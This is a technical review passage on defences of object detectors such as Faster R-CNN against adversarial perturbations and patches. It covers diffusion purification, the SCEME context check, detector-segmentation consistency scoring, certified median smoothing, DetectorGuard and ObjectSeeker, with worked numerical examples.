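A diffusion model learns to turn noise into realistic images by removing a little noise at a time. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) used one to clean the inputs of image classifiers. Their method, DiffPure, adds enough noise to mask the perturbation, then runs the model to recover a clean image. On three datasets, DiffPure beat adversarial training, often by a large margin, even when the attack computed gradients through the whole cleaning process.

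*DiffAttack* (2023) presents a stronger attack on diffusion purification. According to the paper, earlier attacks had failed because of unstable gradients, heavy memory use and the randomness of the noise, and the new attack overcomes these obstacles. In *NADD* (2026), Nguyen, Ta and colleagues call existing diffusion defences impractically slow and attribute their limited robustness to too little noise. Their own defence adds more noise and a correction that keeps the result close to the original.

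All three papers deal with classifiers. There seem to be no published tests of diffusion purification on a two-stage detector, even from 2025 and 2026. Purification would probably be harder for object detection, because noise that masks a perturbation could also erase a pedestrian ten pixels wide.

### Checking whether objects fit the scene

If an attack makes Faster R-CNN classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the rest of the picture may still show a junction with a stop line and a zebra crossing. *Connecting the Dots* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) introduces SCEME, which checks for such mismatches between an object's label and its surroundings.

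SCEME links each region proposal from Faster R-CNN to all the others and to the whole scene. A recurrent network passes information along these links to update each region's features, and its gates control how much of this information each region receives. The gate values and a region's original features together form that region's "context profile".

SCEME has an autoencoder for each class, a network that compresses a profile and then reconstructs it. Each autoencoder is trained only on normal profiles of its class, so it reconstructs unusual ones badly. When the detector labels a region "speed limit", SCEME passes the region's profile to the speed-limit autoencoder and raises an alarm if the reconstruction error is above a threshold. Another autoencoder, for background, is used to detect hidden objects.

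Li, Zhu and colleagues measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked region has a larger error than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. On PASCAL VOC and COCO, SCEME's AUC was between 0.87 and 0.99 for attacks that changed a label, hid an object or created a false one. Feature squeezing, which compares the predictions for an image before and after simplifying it, scored between 0.54 and 0.78.

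An attack detector with a high AUC can still raise too many false alarms in practice. In a test with 1,000 attacked stop signs, SCEME caught 54% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and 74% at a rate of 1%. These rates are per region, so if an image has 50 regions with independent errors, a rate of 1% means a false alarm in about 40% of clean images, and 0.1% means one in about 5%.

It is also unclear how much of SCEME's success comes from context. Without the gate values, it still caught 33% of the stop signs at the 0.1% rate, and its AUC for hidden objects was almost unchanged. On PASCAL VOC images with a single object, it detected label changes as well as it did on images with several. The original features contain some context, but they also describe the object's appearance, which an attack also disturbs.

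The attacker in these tests knew everything about Faster R-CNN but did not try to evade SCEME. Li, Zhu and colleagues also excluded attacks on the RPN, saying none existed, although R-AP had appeared two years earlier.

### Attacks that keep the context consistent

An attacker who knows of a context check can optimize the perturbation to fool both the detector and the check. *ADC* (2021) describes such attacks with full or partial knowledge of the system. On PASCAL VOC and COCO, these attacks typically fooled the detector more than 85% of the time and evaded the context checks more than 80% of the time.

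*Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (2022) considers an attacker who gets no feedback from the target. The attacker first records which classes appear together in a set of ordinary images, then changes the labels of several objects at once so that every resulting pair is one that appears in those images. For example, to make the detector label a car as a boat, the attacker might also make it label a traffic light as a bird. This defeats checks based on which objects occur together. SCEME also uses position, size and background, so a plausible set of labels might not be enough to evade it.

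### Comparing a detector with a second model

Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, who tested RobustDet on Faster R-CNN, also proposed a defence of their own. It runs an object detector and an instance segmentation model, which outlines each object, on the same image. A detection counts as consistent if both models report it with the same label and an IoU above a threshold such as 0.5. With N_det detections from the first model, N_seg from the second and M matches, the consistency score is the harmonic mean of M/N_det and M/N_seg, which simplifies to

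C = 2M / (N_det + N_seg)

If the detector reports ten objects, the segmentation model reports eight, and six match, C is 12/18 = 0.67. If an attack makes the detector report 40 objects, of which only two match the segmentation model's ten, C falls to 4/50 = 0.08. The system flags any image whose C is below a threshold.

Chen, Monteuuis and Petit tested 30 pairs of models on 1,000 driving images, attacked with 40 steps of PGD at ε = 16. Every pair had an AUC above 0.85, and the best reached 0.999. The pair of Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, both with ResNet-50, caught all the attacked images according to the paper's text, but 99.9% according to its table. This pair processed 20 frames per second.

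Surprisingly, the best pairs were similar models. A perturbation computed on Faster R-CNN also cut Mask R-CNN's mAP from 19.8% to 1.5%, but few of the two models' false detections matched.

Unlike SCEME, this check did face an attacker who knew of it. The attacker raised the losses of both models and added a term that made their proposals more alike:

L = β · L_con + (1 − β) · (L_det + L_seg)

L_con measures the similarity, and β sets its weight. The average consistency score was 0.91 on clean images, 0.10 when the attack targeted only the detector, and 0.52 under the aware attack. The aware attack still reduced the two models' mAPs to 1.2% and 2.7%. At the highest β shown, 0.995, the AUC was 0.95, so the check was still useful but no longer close to perfect. The mAP figures show that the detector in this test was the one-stage RetinaNet, paired with Mask R-CNN, so Faster R-CNN's result against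 an aware attacker is unknown.

The score also covers the whole image, which suits attacks that disrupt detections throughout it. Suppose both models find the same 20 objects, and an attack removes one pedestrian from the detector's output. C is then 38/39 = 0.97, higher than the average for clean images. If the attack removes the pedestrian from both outputs, C is 1. The paper reports detecting a physical patch that hid traffic signs, but an attack on one object in a crowded street would be a more demanding test.

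### Median smoothing

A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation below a stated size can change the result by more than a stated amount. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) contains the first such proof for object detectors. Its method treats the detector as a black box, so it works with Faster R-CNN without retraining.

The method makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, and runs the detector on all of them. It then outputs the median of each box coordinate. The median is better than the mean here because outliers barely affect it. If the detector places the left edge of a box at 98, 99, 100, 101 and 400 in five copies, the median is 100 and the mean is about 160.

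The guarantee follows from how little a small perturbation can change the distribution of noisy copies. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and ε here limits the perturbation's Euclidean length instead of its largest pixel change. For any perturbation shorter than ε, the new median lies between two percentiles of the results on the original image:

p_low = Φ(−ε/σ) and p_high = Φ(ε/σ)

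Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Chiang and colleagues used σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36, for pixel values from 0 to 1, which gives the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. With 2,000 copies, these are about the 150th and 1,850th sorted values. To allow for sampling error, the method uses roughly the 100th and 1,900th instead.

Suppose a car occupies the square from 100 to 200 in both directions, and the bounds on the detected box are as follows.

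| Edge | Lower bound | Median | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 94 | 100 | 108 |
| Right | 191 | 200 | 205 |
| Top | 95 | 100 | 106 |
| Bottom | 192 | 200 | 207 |

The method checks all 16 combinations of bounds and finds the box with the lowest IoU. Here that box runs from 108 to 191 horizontally and from 106 to 192 vertically, and its IoU with the car is 0.83 × 0.86 = 0.71. This is above 0.5, so no perturbation within the limit can lower the IoU to 0.5. The label counts as a fifth number, and its two bounds must be identical. With the same uncertainty of several pixels, the box around a car 20 pixels wide could shrink to a width of 3, and the certificate would fail.

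Detectors complicate this because they return lists of varying length. If the detector misses the first object in one noisy copy, every later box moves up one place, and the sorting mixes coordinates of different objects. Chiang and colleagues reduced the problem by grouping boxes by class and position in the image, then ordering each group by location. They also put a denoising network in front of the detector, because the noise is far heavier than any in the detector's training data.

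The table gives AP50 on COCO in percent. Certified AP50 is a lower limit on the score under any attack within the budget.

| Detector | Ordinary | Smoothed, clean images | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 48.7 | 31.9 | 4.2 |
| Mask R-CNN | 51.3 | 30.5 | 1.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 50.5 | 29.9 | 1.5 |

Faster R-CNN lost two fifths of its clean accuracy to gain a guarantee of 1.5%. The two-stage detectors did worse than YOLOv3, but Chiang and colleagues chose the grouping and ordering using YOLOv3, which may have favoured it.

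The budget is also very small. On a scale of 0 to 255, a Euclidean length of 0.36 is about 92. An attacker could change one value by 92 levels, or about 8,400 values by one level each, which is less than 1% of the values in a 640 × 480 colour image. A perturbation that changes every value by 8 levels is more than 80 times as long.

The smoothed detector may be more robust than its certificate implies. Chiang and colleagues used DAG to attack their best version, based on YOLOv3, at the same perturbation budget, and recall fell by only 1.1%. But the attack estimated each gradient from five noisy copies, so a better attack might have reduced recall further.

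Smoothing with 2,000 detector runs per image is too slow for real-time use. Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *DetectorGuard*, timed Faster R-CNN at about 80 milliseconds per COCO image. At that speed, one image takes more than two and a half minutes.

### DetectorGuard

DetectorGuard provides a guarantee against a single patch designed to hide objects. It runs an ordinary detector alongside a second network that marks where objects are. If the second network finds a cluster of object-like positions that no detected box covers, the system raises an alarm and outputs no boxes.

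The second network is hard to fool because each of its features depends on a square only 33 pixels wide. Neighbouring features are 8 pixels apart, so a 32 × 32 patch can affect at most 8 × 8 = 64 of the 2,304 features in a 416 × 416 image. The network also sets negative class scores to zero, so an attacker trying to hide an object can at most reduce the affected scores to zero. To certify an object, Xiang and Mittal zero those scores for every allowed patch position and check that a cluster always remains on the object.

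The detector finds a certified object in the clean image, and under attack the system either reports a box covering part of the object or raises an alarm. The guarantee does not cover the label or how well the box fits. It also does not prevent an attacker from triggering alarms, which could itself be a useful attack against a car that stops when an alarm is raised.

With a Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC, DetectorGuard certified 25.7% of objects against patches far from the object, 19.4% against patches close to it and 8.0% against patches on it. On COCO, it certified 10.7%, 6.8% and 2.0%. Small objects were the hardest to certify. Clean AP50 on PASCAL VOC fell only from 90.0% to 89.6%, with false alarms on just 2.9% of clean images. The running time hardly changed with two graphics processors.

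### ObjectSeeker

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) removed the need for alarms. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image and runs the detector on each side of every line with the other side blacked out, which makes 120 runs in addition to the one on the full image. Unless the patch is large enough to cross every line, some of these masks hide it completely, and the detector then works on pixels the attacker never touched.

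The system must then merge the duplicate boxes without letting the attacker delete the good ones. It drops a box from a masked image only if a box of the same class from the full image covers more than 60% of it. It groups the remaining boxes and outputs one box around each group.

Suppose an object covers 10,000 pixels and a patch sits on its right edge. With the right side masked, the detector draws a box of 6,000 pixels, 500 of them outside the object. A box from the full image can replace this one only if it covers more than 3,600 of those 6,000 pixels. At most 500 of these covered pixels lie outside the object, so the new box covers more than 3,100 of the object's pixels, or more than 31% of the object. An object is certified if such a box exists for every allowed patch position.

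ObjectSeeker therefore guarantees a box with the correct label that covers part of the object. In the main results, covering any part is enough, so the box may be too small to count as a detection under AP50, and a box that covers the entire image would also qualify. The guarantee also does not limit false boxes.

Xiang and colleagues compared the two defences on a Mask R-CNN with a Swin backbone, using a square patch that covers 1% of the image. The table gives the percentage of objects certified.

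| Dataset | Patch position | DetectorGuard | ObjectSeeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | Far from the object | 31.2 | 68.0 |
| PASCAL VOC | Close to the object | 23.0 | 55.2 |
| PASCAL VOC | On the object | 10.4 | 22.5 |
| COCO | Far from the object | 11.4 | 34.9 |
| COCO | Close to the object | 6.8 | 24.8 |
| COCO | On the object | 2.4 | 11.7 |

ObjectSeeker certified at least twice as many objects in every row, even though it also guarantees the label. Clean AP50 fell by about one point. If the attacker can put the patch anywhere, the rows for patches on the object apply, and most objects have no guarantee.

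The one-stage YOLOR had fewer certified objects than the two-stage Mask R-CNN on PASCAL VOC but more on COCO, so these results don't favour either family. ObjectSeeker reached 25 frames per second with YOLOR on PASCAL VOC, using eight graphics processors and further optimisation. DetectorGuard certified more objects than ObjectSeeker when running time was limited to less than about 20 times the detector's normal running time.
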